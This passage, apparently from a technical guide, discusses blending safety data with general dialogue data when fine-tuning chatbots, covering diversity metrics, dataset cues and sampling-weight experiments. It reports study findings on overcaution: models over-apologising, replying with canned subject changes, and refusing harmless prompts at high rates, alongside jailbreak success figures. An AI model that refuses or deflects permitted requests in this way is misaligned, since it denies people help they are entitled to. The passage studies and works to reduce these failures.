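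Any single score also does not show what the repetition looks like, as *Beyond One Output* (2026) observes. Printing the 20 most common replies in each sample takes a minute and will often show the problem directly.

### Many conversations, or one conversation many times

Response diversity can mean variety across conversations, with one reply to each, or variety across repeated answers to one conversation. A model may have either without the other. Suppose a model gives a different, suitable reply to each of 100 conversations, but always gives the same reply when a conversation is repeated. A second model ignores what the user wrote and picks at random from 20 stock apologies. The second model is worse, but its repeated answers vary much more.

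Entropy connects the two kinds of variety. For conversations X and replies Y,

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid X) + I(X;Y)$$

The left side is the entropy of all replies pooled. H(Y | X) is the entropy of repeated replies to the same conversation, averaged over conversations. The mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much the reply depends on the conversation. The mutual information is log 100 for the model with fixed replies and zero for the one with random apologies.

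Variety across conversations is the more useful measure for detecting leakage, forgetting and collapse. Leakage raises the rate of "sorry" and the top-five share in ordinary contexts. Forgetting lowers variety in those contexts without raising the rate of "sorry", for instance when every reply mentions the same few hobbies. Collapse raises the top-five share in safety contexts, even while safety classifier scores steadily improve.

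Sampling several replies to the same conversation shows whether the model's probabilities for that conversation have narrowed. If they have, a user who asks for a second joke may get the first one again. Beam search doesn't work for this test because it returns the same reply every time.

### Perplexity, word overlap and human preference

Papers on dialogue safety usually report three other quality measures. None of them measures diversity, but a developer still needs them because varied replies may be bad.

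Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A model that gives every token of a reply a probability of 1/15 has a perplexity of 15 on that reply. Researchers often compute perplexity on human replies, where a rise after training can reveal forgetting. But the calculation doesn't involve generating replies, so it can miss the effects of decoding. In the earlier example of an ambiguous context, apologies had only 10% of the probability, yet beam search returned one every time. If training had this effect in every ordinary context, the chatbot would produce only apologies. Each human reply would still keep nine-tenths of its former probability, so perplexity on a 20-token reply would rise by only about 0.5%.

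Others, including Khalatbari and colleagues, test fluency by computing the perplexity of the model's own replies. Stock sentences do well on this test because they are easy to predict.

Word-overlap F1 compares the model's reply with the human one. Precision P is the fraction of the model's words that occur in the human reply, recall R is the fraction of the human's words that occur in the model's, and

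$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the human wrote "I'm sorry I upset you" and the model wrote "I'm sorry I hurt you", four of five words match in each direction and F1 is 0.8. A model can keep getting such scores by repeating one apology, provided that the human replies are apologies too. BLEU has the same weakness when the references are human text. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that a generator which repeats one sentence from the reference collection scores 100%. In the experiments by Meade and colleagues, F1 rose on unsafe conversations while the replies became less varied, as measured by Self-BLEU.

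In ACUTE-Eval, a human judge reads two whole conversations side by side, each with a different chatbot, and picks the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. Researchers report how often each chatbot wins and test whether the result could be due to chance. With 100 judgements, for example, a 60 to 40 win just misses the usual 5% level of significance. Choosing between two conversations is easier to do consistently than rating one on a scale, and reading whole conversations lets judges notice when a chatbot repeats itself.

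Judges who see only one conversation from each chatbot cannot notice repetition between conversations. A chatbot may win every comparison by giving the same graceful apology each time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model can settle on a few outputs that all score well, so scoring outputs one at a time does not reveal the collapse. To detect it, a human or machine judge would have to see many replies together and assess how much they differ.

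### Ways the numbers mislead

**Length.** Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. If the chatbot in the example gave the same ten replies to ten more messages, distinct-1 would drop from 0.48 to 24/100 = 0.24, even though its behaviour had not changed and the effective number was still 4.2. This matters most when safety training shortens the replies, because distinct-n may then rise and hide a collapse in variety. The simplest remedy is to cut the replies from before and after training to the same total number of words.

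Karouzos and colleagues instead divide the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random choice. For C draws from V equally likely n-grams, the expected number is $V\big(1-(1-1/V)^C\big)$. Schaeffer and colleagues used a cruder check for length when they reworded prompts to get more varied metaphors. The rewordings changed the typical answer length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original, but the one that increased variety most produced the shortest answers, so length could not explain the gain.

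Incoherent text can score as highly varied. A chatbot that emitted random words would score close to 1 on distinct-2 and close to 0 on Self-BLEU. Milder cases are harder to spot. When Karouzos and colleagues turned off written reasoning in Olmo 3's Think model, its answers to school mathematics problems scored as more logically different from one another (0.87 against 0.70), but accuracy fell by 18%. The extra variety came largely from wrong answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns against relying on raw diversity scores when many outputs are poor. A developer can have people mark which replies fit their conversations, then measure variety among only those replies and report how many there were.

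Decoding settings alone can change a model's measured variety. Li and colleagues scored one trained model twice on Twitter conversations, and distinct-2 was 38% higher with greedy search (0.148) than with their standard search (0.107). Changing the temperature can have a similar effect, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. Karouzos and colleagues used one temperature for every version of Olmo 3, although its developers recommend a higher one for the base model. For a product, the settings to test are the ones users will get.

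A Self-BLEU score depends on the longest n-gram it includes. For one model in the *Texygen* paper, it was 0.916 with word pairs and 0.408 with runs of up to five words. The score also tends to rise with the number of replies, because more references give more chances of a match. Meade and colleagues used 128 replies, while the word2vec paper used 1,000 and describes the number used by Zhu and colleagues as unclear. Large samples require a lot of computation because the work grows with the square of the sample size, according to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021).

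*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports that the official program compared new outputs with references left over from its first run. After a repair, every model scored exactly 1, as would happen if each sentence remained among its own references. Running the program on another set of replies and then, without restarting it, on the ten-reply example checks for both faults. The example should score about 0.60.

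In one of their methods, Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to decide which training examples should have a safe reply as their target. If the same classifier is then used to score the trained model, the score will miss any unsafe replies the classifier fails to detect. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are unsafe and the classifier detects four-fifths of them. Training could remove every kind it detects and leave the rest. The measured rate of unsafe replies would then fall from 16% to zero, while the true rate would still be 4%.

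Meade and colleagues used three automatic checks: the classifier from Xu and colleagues, a public toxicity detector called Perspective API, and a list of offensive words. They caution that Perspective API scores each message without its context, so it would probably pass "You're right" as a reply to a racist remark. The safest check is to have people label a random sample of replies, including ones that every classifier has passed.

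### Diversity benchmarks for language models

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. They wrote 100 prompts that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models each answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

The main score is the number of distinct answers among the ten. Two answers count as the same if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, as when a story is retold with new names. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, the classifier agreed with people 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix, so small differences in score between models mean little.

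A second score, called utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability 0.8, so later answers count for less:

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + 0.8\, n_2 u_2 + 0.8^2\, n_3 u_3 + \dots + 0.8^9\, n_{10} u_{10}}{1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^9}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times scores 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers of that quality scores 8.

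| Model | Different answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers of all 20 models but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, so counting different answers is not enough. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence about measurement methods than about current products.

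Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and as a group they gave more varied answers than most of the models. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers that the paper prints. The comparison is a little unfair, because one person asked repeatedly would also name the same car. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much variety users want. When the researchers asked three models for a different answer each time and kept the earlier answers in context, the models' answers were roughly as varied as the human group's.

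A count can also depend on the format of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined *Artificial Hivemind*, the study by Jiang and colleagues, by collecting 750 answers to a request for a metaphor for time, 132 of which were lists of several comparisons. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 with the lists included and 1.9 among answers that gave only one metaphor. Of those single-metaphor answers, 85% compared time to a river.

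*CreativityNeuro* (2026) uses a measure close to the top-five share. In a test where models had to name words as unrelated to each other as possible, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families.

These benchmarks can supplement the ordinary sample in a before-and-after test, but they cannot replace the safety sample. *NoveltyBench* filtered inappropriate requests out of its ChatGPT conversations, and Jiang and colleagues kept only non-toxic ones, so a model could do well on both benchmarks and still answer every complaint with the same apology.

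Small samples also miss rare replies. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) generated about a million poems and found that they looked much alike as a whole, but that the uncommon ones were remarkably diverse. Measures of self-similarity can miss this diversity because the common poems dominate the average. A low effective number from a few hundred replies is therefore good evidence that users will usually get similar replies, but weak evidence that the model can no longer write anything else.

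## Choosing and preparing the general dialogue data

General dialogue data should cover the conversations at risk of leakage. It should also match the safety data in format, or the model may learn to tell the two apart by incidental formatting differences. Most of the early experiments used Blended Skill Talk (BST), whose strengths and gaps both result from how it was collected.

### How Blended Skill Talk was made

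*Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) started from three existing English datasets, each built around one skill. In ConvAI2, pairs of workers get to know each other while playing characters described by a persona, which is a few sentences such as "I have a pet hamster". Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations on about 1,250 topics, informed by Wikipedia. In Empathetic Dialogues, one person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with sympathy. A model trained on all three might use each skill in its own kind of conversation but be unable to switch between skills.

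To collect examples of switching, the researchers paired workers and gave each a two-sentence persona that the other could not see. Each conversation began with two messages copied from one of the three older datasets, chosen at random. At every turn, one worker in each pair also saw three suggested replies, one from a model trained on each older dataset. These were meant to stop workers from settling into one style or writing generic remarks. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and they used a suggestion in 20.5% of messages.

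One conversation began with video game design. The guided worker accepted a suggestion, in the style of Wizard of Wikipedia, about games as works of art. The pair then discussed relaxing after work, a son who collects bugs, and football. The guided worker could not play football for fear of breaking a pair of cat-eye glasses, which were part of the worker's persona.

Other workers labelled the messages in over 700 conversations as personal background, personal situations, knowledge or empathy. More than 70% of these conversations contained at least three of the four. Personal background and personal situations made up 59% of all labels, so people in BST largely talk about themselves.

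The finished set has 4,819 conversations for training, 1,009 for tuning and 980 for testing. The training conversations average 11.2 messages each. No worker contributed to more than one part, so a model cannot do well on the test by learning the habits of particular workers.

### Strengths and gaps

BST suits blending with safety data because a small amount of it contains many kinds of reply. It also includes "sorry" as an expression of sympathy, as in "Im sorry to hear that", whereas speakers in SaFeRDialogues nearly always use the word to admit a fault. Training on both gives a model at least some examples of responding to bad news differently from a complaint.

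BST's main weakness for safety work is its lack of hostile or difficult messages. Smith and colleagues discarded conversations in which a safety classifier flagged a message, which removed insults and may also have removed harmless remarks that the classifier mistook for insults. BST therefore probably contains few exchanges like the one about voting rights.

BST is also small, with the fewest conversations of the nine dialogue datasets that Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared in *ProsocialDialog*. They also ran a sentiment classifier on several large dialogue datasets and found the existing ones mostly agreeable in tone. They link this to chatbots' tendency to agree with almost anything, so adding more cheerful small talk to the training data could make a chatbot more likely to agree with an unpleasant remark.

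All of BST is in English, and no message may exceed 30 words. That limit is reasonable for a small-talk chatbot, but a current assistant trained on BST could learn to give very short answers. BST also has few examples of the tasks people now give assistants, such as writing code or summarising a document.

### What general data does without safety examples

Xu and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model before and after fine-tuning on BST and the three older datasets. The fine-tuning data included no examples written to teach safety.

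| Test | Reddit model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies to Reddit conversations | 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Flagged replies to ConvAI2 conversations | 8.1% | 1.8% |
| Acceptable replies in hostile conversations | 57.2% | 55.0% |

An automatic classifier produced the first two rows, and human judges produced the third. The improvement was large in ordinary conversation. The fine-tuned model's replies to ConvAI2 conversations even triggered the classifier less often than the human replies did (3.9%).

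The hostile test used 180 conversations, so the fall from 57.2% to 55.0% means four fewer acceptable replies. This difference is too small to show that the model got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either, probably because the new data contained few hostile messages.

General data can still change how a model responds to criticism. Ung and colleagues fine-tuned a version of DialoGPT on BST alone, and it apologised in 19.2% of its replies to complaints, more than any other model they tested that had not trained on SaFeRDialogues. A developer who compares a blended model only with the original may therefore credit the safety data with gains that came from the general data. A control model trained only on the general data helps separate the two effects and is worth including in any new experiment.

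### The persona experiment

Ung and colleagues trained on SaFeRDialogues and BST with equal weight, after removing the personas from BST because SaFeRDialogues has none. To measure the effect of this removal, they also trained a version with the personas left in. In general conversation, 25% of that version's replies contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those replies used it appropriately. By comparison, "sorry to hear that" is among the ten most common four-word phrases in BST but occurs in fewer than 0.5% of its messages.

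Under the earlier formula for π(x), a conversation without a persona could only have come from the safety data, even if it was about gardening. Adding more BST conversations would not have corrected this, because they would all have had personas.

Removing the personas took away this cue, but the voting-rights exchange shows that others remained.

Smith and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined the three older datasets. ConvAI2 has personas and Wizard of Wikipedia has topics, so a model could learn to talk about itself whenever it saw a persona. They fixed this in the opposite way, by adding personas and topics to the conversations that lacked them.

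Either fix makes the datasets match, so the choice depends on how the chatbot will run. If every real conversation will begin with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), both datasets should have one. If real conversations won't have one, it is better to remove it from both datasets.

### Other cues to match

Personas are easy to notice because they sit at the top of the conversation. The same problem can arise from less visible differences.

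| Cue | How it could give the dataset away | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One set has lower-case text or odd spacing | Apply the same clean-up to both |
| Length | The SaFeRDialogues reply always follows exactly five messages | Cut conversations in both sets to the same range of lengths |
| Speaker labels | One set says "User" and the other "Person 1" | Use one pair of labels |
| System prompt | Only one set has instructions or a persona | Add to both or remove from both |
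| Topic | Only the safety data mentions race or crime | Add ordinary conversations on those topics |

Topic is the hardest to repair because it cannot simply be deleted. Ung and colleagues list "women", "race", "illegal" and "violence" among the words that rose most in frequency rank between BST and the complaints in SaFeRDialogues. A model could learn from this that a conversation mentioning women probably needs an apology. Kim and colleagues warn that systems that avoid whole subjects can block safe conversations about gender and race, and so exclude the people who want to have them. The general data therefore needs ordinary conversations on these subjects, with replies that engage with what the person said.

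Before training, a developer can look for cues by building a small classifier that predicts which dataset a conversation came from, using only surface features such as the number of messages, their average length and the share of capital letters. With equal numbers of conversations from the two datasets, random guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the dialogue model can probably use the same features to tell the datasets apart.

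After training, the developer can run a second check by changing one feature of the ordinary test conversations at a time and counting the apologies again. If removing the system prompt raises the rate of "sorry" from 2% to 20%, the model has learned to rely on the prompt.

### Four blends compared

Later projects used BST alongside other datasets.

| Model | Safety data | General data |
|---|---|---|
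| Ung and colleagues' chatbot | SaFeRDialogues | BST without personas |
| Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned baseline | ProsocialDialog, SaFeRDialogues | ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues, BST |
| Prost | ProsocialDialog | DailyDialog, Topical-Chat, PersonaChat, Wizard of Wikipedia, Empathetic Dialogues, BST |
| BlenderBot 3 | SaFeRDialogues | Many conversation, question-answering and task datasets, including BST, plus pre-training text |

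The starting models explain some of the differences. Ung and colleagues mostly worked with BlenderBot, which had already trained on BST and its sister datasets, so BST mainly reinforced what the model had already learned. Kim and colleagues built Prost from the same Reddit model that BlenderBot started from, so their general data had to teach polite conversation as well as preserve variety, which is a reason to use more of it.

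The safety data also differs. ProsocialDialog has 58,137 dialogues in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, makes troubling remarks and human workers respond with constructive criticism. In one, a speaker plans to pull a fire alarm as a prank and is told that this is a mean way to waste time. Kim and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained only on this data would tend to be negative. The general data in Prost's blend therefore had to keep the model from criticizing too much, whereas Ung and colleagues used theirs to keep their model from apologizing too much.

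ProsocialDialog contains both replies that criticise and replies that don't, a contrast that SaFeRDialogues lacks. Workers could reply freely when they found nothing wrong with a conversation, and they wrote something encouraging when the other speaker accepted the criticism. A model can therefore learn from one dataset, in one format, that some replies should criticise and others should not.

To prevent over-apology, Meade and colleagues added three general datasets to the safe replies used to train OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. Anyone copying this blend should check whether their software includes the personas when it formats ConvAI2 and BST, because including them will bring back the cue that Ung and colleagues removed.

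*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest of the four models, which has 175 billion parameters. The model performs several tasks, such as writing a search query or recalling a fact about the user, and special codes in the input indicate which one to perform. When it writes a reply, the input may include a search result, a memory or a key word from the conversation, each marked by its own code.

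SaFeRDialogues seems to appear only among the plain replies, which have no memory or key word, while BST appears only among replies that have one. If these had been the only two datasets, a plain input would have signalled an apology, just as a missing persona did. But six other sources of ordinary conversation also appear in plain form, so the format does not identify the safety data. A broad blend helps because the more general datasets it includes, the less likely they are all to differ from the safety data in the same accidental way.

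Shuster and colleagues used both blending and a separate safety classifier for BlenderBot 3. Their evaluations indicated that the classifier was safer than training the chatbot itself to change the subject.

These projects cannot show which general data worked best, because they also differed in their starting models and safety data. A fair test would keep those fixed and change only the general data.

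### General data for current models

**Instruction data.** For assistants, pairs of requests and helpful answers now serve the purpose that BST served for chatbots. The ordinary instructions in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* are an example. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a typical mix of 10,000 examples. Half are safety prompts, and the rest come from Alpaca and Dolly (collections of everyday instructions), UltraChat (longer conversations) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

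In one version of this set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers to both halves. Using a single writer removes differences in style that could reveal which half an example came from. However, the instructions to Claude labeled each prompt as safety or general and asked for a clear refusal to the safety prompts. A harmless prompt placed in the safety group by mistake could therefore get a refusal as its target answer.

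General data from a single writer may also be less varied. The 2025 study of repeated answers across 25 models gives reason to expect this, so the effective number of replies and the most common openings are worth computing before training on the data. Instruction data also contains little small talk, so a companion chatbot still needs ordinary conversation, from BST or something newer.

**Replayed pre-training text.** Shuster and colleagues continued some of the original pre-training while they fine-tuned BlenderBot 3. They thought this might stop a large model from overfitting and help it keep its general language ability. Replay could also preserve the model's knowledge of subjects that no dialogue dataset covers. But most of this text is not a reply to anybody, so the model learns little from it about when to apologise, and replay is better at preventing forgetting than leakage.

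**The model's own earlier answers.** A developer can also have the original model answer ordinary prompts and use those answers as training targets. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that locate objects in pictures. Its training set combines refusals of harmful requests, the original model's answers to harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and ordinary object-finding examples to preserve that ability.

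The mathematics gives a good reason for the method. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $p$ those of the model in training. If the answers to prompt x are random samples from $p_0$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) = H_0(x) + \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

$H_0(x)$ is the entropy of the original model's answers, which training cannot change. The last term is the divergence that tracked forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments, here measured on ordinary prompts. It is zero at the start of training, so on average the general examples do not push an unchanged model in any direction. Once the safety data moves the model away from its old answers, the general examples pull it back.

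This works only if the answers are random samples at a temperature of 1. Suppose the original model responds to a prompt asking for a joke with its most common joke 30% of the time. If the developer saves only the most probable answer, every training example for that prompt contains that joke, and training pushes its probability towards 100%, reducing the variety the data was meant to protect.

Even random samples reproduce the original model's faults. If the original model already refuses harmless requests or tells the same few jokes, the new model will learn to do the same. People or a classifier should at least remove the unwarranted refusals.

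**Harmless requests that look harmful** fill the gap that BST leaves, because they show the model when not to give the safe reply. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trains on harmful prompts, ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. GPT-4o wrote all the target answers, refusing only the harmful prompts. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) uses a similar mix for a small Brazilian Portuguese model, combining refusals with general data and examples of help with harmless requests.

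*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the effect of adding such prompts. The researchers trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on difficult harmful prompts alone, then repeated the training with an equal number of added harmless prompts that were worded like attempts to trick the model. Each range in the table covers the training methods and test sets they compared.

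| Test | 8B, harmful only | 8B, mixed | 3B, harmful only | 3B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts that look like attacks | 74–84% | 30–51% | 90–94% | 52–72% |
| Refused plain harmless prompts | 32–36% | 14–17% | 44–55% | 14–19% |
| Successful attacks on WildJailbreak | 2.1–3.1% | 5.1–7.9% | 0.9–1.1% | 3.4–6.8% |

Adding harmless prompts, all written to look like attacks, cut refusals of plain harmless prompts by more than half. The models still refused many harmless prompts that looked like attacks, and more real attacks succeeded. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. The comparison was with training that had no harmless prompts at all, so it does not show how much of the benefit plain ones would have provided.

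For a chatbot trained on SaFeRDialogues, the equivalent would be conversations in which someone uses the language of complaint about something other than the chatbot. A user might call an old law sexist, describe a rude customer, or say "That's awful" about a friend's accident. The target reply would discuss the law, the customer or the friend. Workers could write a few hundred of these in the same six-message format as the safety data, so that only the meaning of the fifth message indicates whether an apology is due. Some should be kept back for testing.

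## Setting the proportion of safety data to general data

The safety share λ depends on how the training program draws examples as well as on how many there are in each dataset. If the program mixes by size, it shuffles both datasets together and draws every example equally often, so the larger dataset gets the larger share. If it mixes by sampling weight, it first picks a dataset with a fixed probability and then picks an example from it, so the developer can choose any share.

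SaFeRDialogues has 6,305 training dialogues, each with one reply to learn. Suppose the general data contains 50,000 replies, roughly what BST supplies if every message after the first in a conversation counts as one. Mixing by size gives λ = 6,305/56,305, or 11%. With equal weights, as in the experiment by Ung and colleagues, λ is 50%. In general, after N draws the average number of times each example has come up is

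$$r_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\lambda N}{n_{\text{safe}}}, \qquad r_{\text{gen}} = \frac{(1-\lambda)N}{n_{\text{gen}}}$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{gen}}$ are the sizes of the two datasets. For 100,000 draws:

| Safety share | Times each safety reply comes up | Times each general reply comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 11% (by size) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 1.0 |
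| 80% | 12.7 | 0.4 |

The proportion is harder to choose when the general dataset is larger. BlenderBot's fine-tuning data had about 460,000 messages. If it were mixed with SaFeRDialogues in proportion to size, safety data would make up only 1.4% of the total. Equal weights would repeat each safety dialogue 73 times during one pass through the general data, enough that the model would probably memorise the apologies.

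A developer can also leave the sampling unchanged and multiply the loss on each safety example. In the 50,000-reply case, a factor of 7.9 produces the same average update as equal weights.

Reply length matters too, because the loss adds up over tokens. If safety replies average 20 tokens and general replies average 200, safety data that makes up half the examples contributes about 9% of the tokens. The gap is rarely this large in small talk, but an assistant's ordinary answers can easily be ten times as long as its refusals.

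### Baking canned replies into the model

Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of sampling weights. Their "baked-in" safety method teaches the chatbot itself to give the canned replies.

1. A safety classifier checks each training example, looking at the last message of the conversation and at the human reply to it.
2. If it flags either one, the program replaces the human reply with a canned one. In one example, somebody writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original answer returns the hatred. The new target offers to talk about Party City instead.
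3. The program keeps altered and unaltered examples in separate pools. A weight sets how often it draws from the altered pool.

The weight was needed because hostile data can contain so many flagged examples that canned replies dominate the training. In a related experiment, deleting flagged examples from the Reddit data left only 70% of it.

The researchers fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with two kinds of canned reply: a fixed noncommittal sentence and a change of subject. They then collected replies to 2,000 conversations from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2. They used a classifier to flag unsafe replies and computed F1 on the ConvAI2 conversations.

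| Canned reply | Weight | Flagged, Reddit | Canned, Reddit | Canned, ConvAI2 | F1, ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 10.0% | none | none | 0.182 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.1 | 4.5% | 17.1% | 0.2% | 0.188 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2 | 2.2% | 45.8% | 0.2% | 0.188 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.3 | 1.8% | 50.4% | 1.2% | 0.189 |
| Fixed sentence | 1.0 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0.187 |
| Change of subject | 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.186 |
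| Change of subject | 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% | 0.1% | 0.187 |
| Change of subject | 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% | 0.2% | 0.186 |
| Change of subject | 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% | 0.2% | 0.187 |

These weights are relative, so they can't be used directly as shares of the training data. A safety weight of 0.3 would be a 23% share (0.3/1.3) if all the general data together had a weight of 1, but a 7% share (0.3/4.3) if each of BlenderBot's four general datasets had a weight of 1.

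### Where the variety went

F1 hardly changed as the weight rose, but it does not reflect how much variety was lost in the Reddit conversations. F1 was measured on ConvAI2, where the fixed-sentence model gave a canned reply only 2.3% of the time even at weight 1.0. In the Reddit conversations, the same model gave one sentence as 83.4% of its replies.

Many of those canned replies were probably misplaced. If the classifier would flag about 30% of the Reddit test examples, as it did in the training data, then at least 53% of the model's replies were canned replies to examples the classifier would not flag. The share of misplaced replies is likely higher, because some of the flagged examples had a harmless message and an offensive human reply, which the model was not given.

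Reddit's style may have been the model's cue to change the subject. If most of the altered examples came from Reddit and the unaltered ones came from tidier conversations between paid workers, a model could fit the data fairly well by changing the subject whenever a message looked like it came from Reddit.

ConvAI2 was also an easy test for leakage, because its training conversations were part of the general data and the model had practised ordinary replies to very similar messages. The low rate of canned replies on ConvAI2 is good evidence that blending in general data limits leakage in the kinds of conversation that data includes. It is much weaker evidence for unfamiliar kinds, such as a user asking for help with a recipe.

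The two kinds of canned reply made the model similarly safe when it used them equally often. The fixed sentence made up about half of the Reddit replies at a weight of 0.3, while the change of subject needed a weight of 1.0 to do so. The flagged rates at those weights were 1.8% and 2.1%, respectively.

Decoding may explain this. Under the earlier inequality, the decoder selects a safe reply when π(x)a exceeds (1 − π(x))b, where a and b are the probabilities of the most common safe wording and the most common ordinary one. For the fixed sentence, a is 1 because there is only one wording. For the change of subject, a is about 0.0009 because the probability is divided among 1,087 topics. If b is 0.001, the decoder selects the fixed sentence once π(x) passes 0.1%, but it selects a change of subject only once π(x) passes 52%. Beam search would narrow this gap, because all the subject changes start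 with the same words and can push other replies out of the beam early. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to run a new sweep whenever the safe replies change.

### How general data can wash safety out

Xu and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 400 million parameters, from scratch. In one version, they replaced half of the flagged Reddit examples with changes of subject and discarded the rest. If 30% of the data was flagged, changes of subject made up 15 of every 85 remaining examples, or about 18%. They then fine-tuned the model on BST and its three sister datasets, with or without more changes of subject.

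| Training | Flagged, Reddit | F1, ConvAI2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit only, unaltered | 15.9% | 0.153 |
| Reddit only, with subject changes | 0.05% | 0.072 |
| The same, then general data | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| The same, then general data and subject changes | 6.1% | 0.187 |
| The same, then general data and triple-weight subject changes | 0.2% | 0.186 |

Before fine-tuning, the model almost never gave an unsafe reply, but it changed the subject so often that its F1 was half that of the model trained on unaltered data. These changes of subject show leakage into conversations the general data doesn't cover, since the model had not yet trained on ConvAI2.

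Fine-tuning on general data alone then removed nearly all of this model's safety, although the same datasets had made the ordinary Reddit model safer. The lost safety had consisted mostly of a habit of changing the subject, and nothing in the new data maintained that habit. Models trained on Reddit with the flagged examples deleted did not depend on a canned reply for their safety, and they remained much safer after the same fine-tuning, with 6.8% of replies flagged.

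Adding the subject changes back restored safety, but the extent depended on the weight. The flagged rate fell by about half at the ordinary weight, and tripling the weight brought it almost to zero while F1 stayed nearly constant. Testing only the ordinary weight would have made the method look mediocre. The comparison doesn't include how many Reddit conversations ended in a change of subject, though results from the larger models suggest that many did.

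The order of the data also matters. If a developer trains on safety data first and general data second, the last stage contains no safety data, whatever the overall proportion. Safety examples should therefore stay in the mix until training ends.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) mixed 4,000 pairs of harmful queries and safe responses with 4,000 to 20,000 general instructions, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. More general data protected the models' general abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

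### How people judged the baked-in models

For human evaluation, Xu and colleagues chose the fixed-sentence model with weight 0.3 and the subject-changing model with weight 1.5. One group of judges used ACUTE-Eval to compare chatbots on ordinary conversations, and another judged replies in the 180 hostile conversations.

| Model | Preferred, against plain BlenderBot | Acceptable under attack |
|---|---|---|
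| Plain BlenderBot | no comparison | 55.0% |
| Fixed sentence, fine-tuned | 40 to 60 | not judged |
| Change of subject, fine-tuned | 46 to 54 | 75.6% |
| Change of subject, from pre-training onwards | 45 to 55 | 68.3% |
| BlenderBot with a separate classifier | 45 to 55 | 87.2% |

Only the fixed-sentence model's loss was statistically significant. The researchers think this is because an offer to discuss a new topic gives the other person something to respond to, while a bland sentence doesn't.

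The canned sentence may not account for the whole loss. In ConvAI2, that model used it in 1.2% of replies. At that rate, about 8% of conversations with seven bot replies would include it. Even if the model lost all of those conversations and half of the rest, it would still win 46% overall, not the 40% it did. Either the model used the sentence more often with people than in ConvAI2, or its other replies had also become duller, or chance widened the gap. Reading a sample of the conversations would help to identify the cause.

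The model trained on subject changes from pre-training onwards gives reason to be cautious about automatic scores. It changed the subject in 97.2% of the Reddit conversations, and the classifier flagged 0.1% of its replies. But in hostile conversations, judges found nearly a third of its replies unacceptable, and it did worse than the fine-tuned model, which changed the subject far less often. The hostile conversations differ from the Reddit ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but giving more canned replies did not guarantee greater safety.

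A chatbot with a separate guard did better under attack than any of the models trained to be safe. The fine-tuned model learned from a classifier's labels but reached only 75.6%, while the chatbot guarded by that same classifier reached 87.2%. The fine-tuned model did better in friendly chat, where it changed the subject in 0.0% of its replies, compared with 2.6% for the guarded chatbot. Training may have made the model less likely than the classifier to treat harmless remarks as unsafe, but also more likely to miss real attacks.

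### Small shares in early assistants

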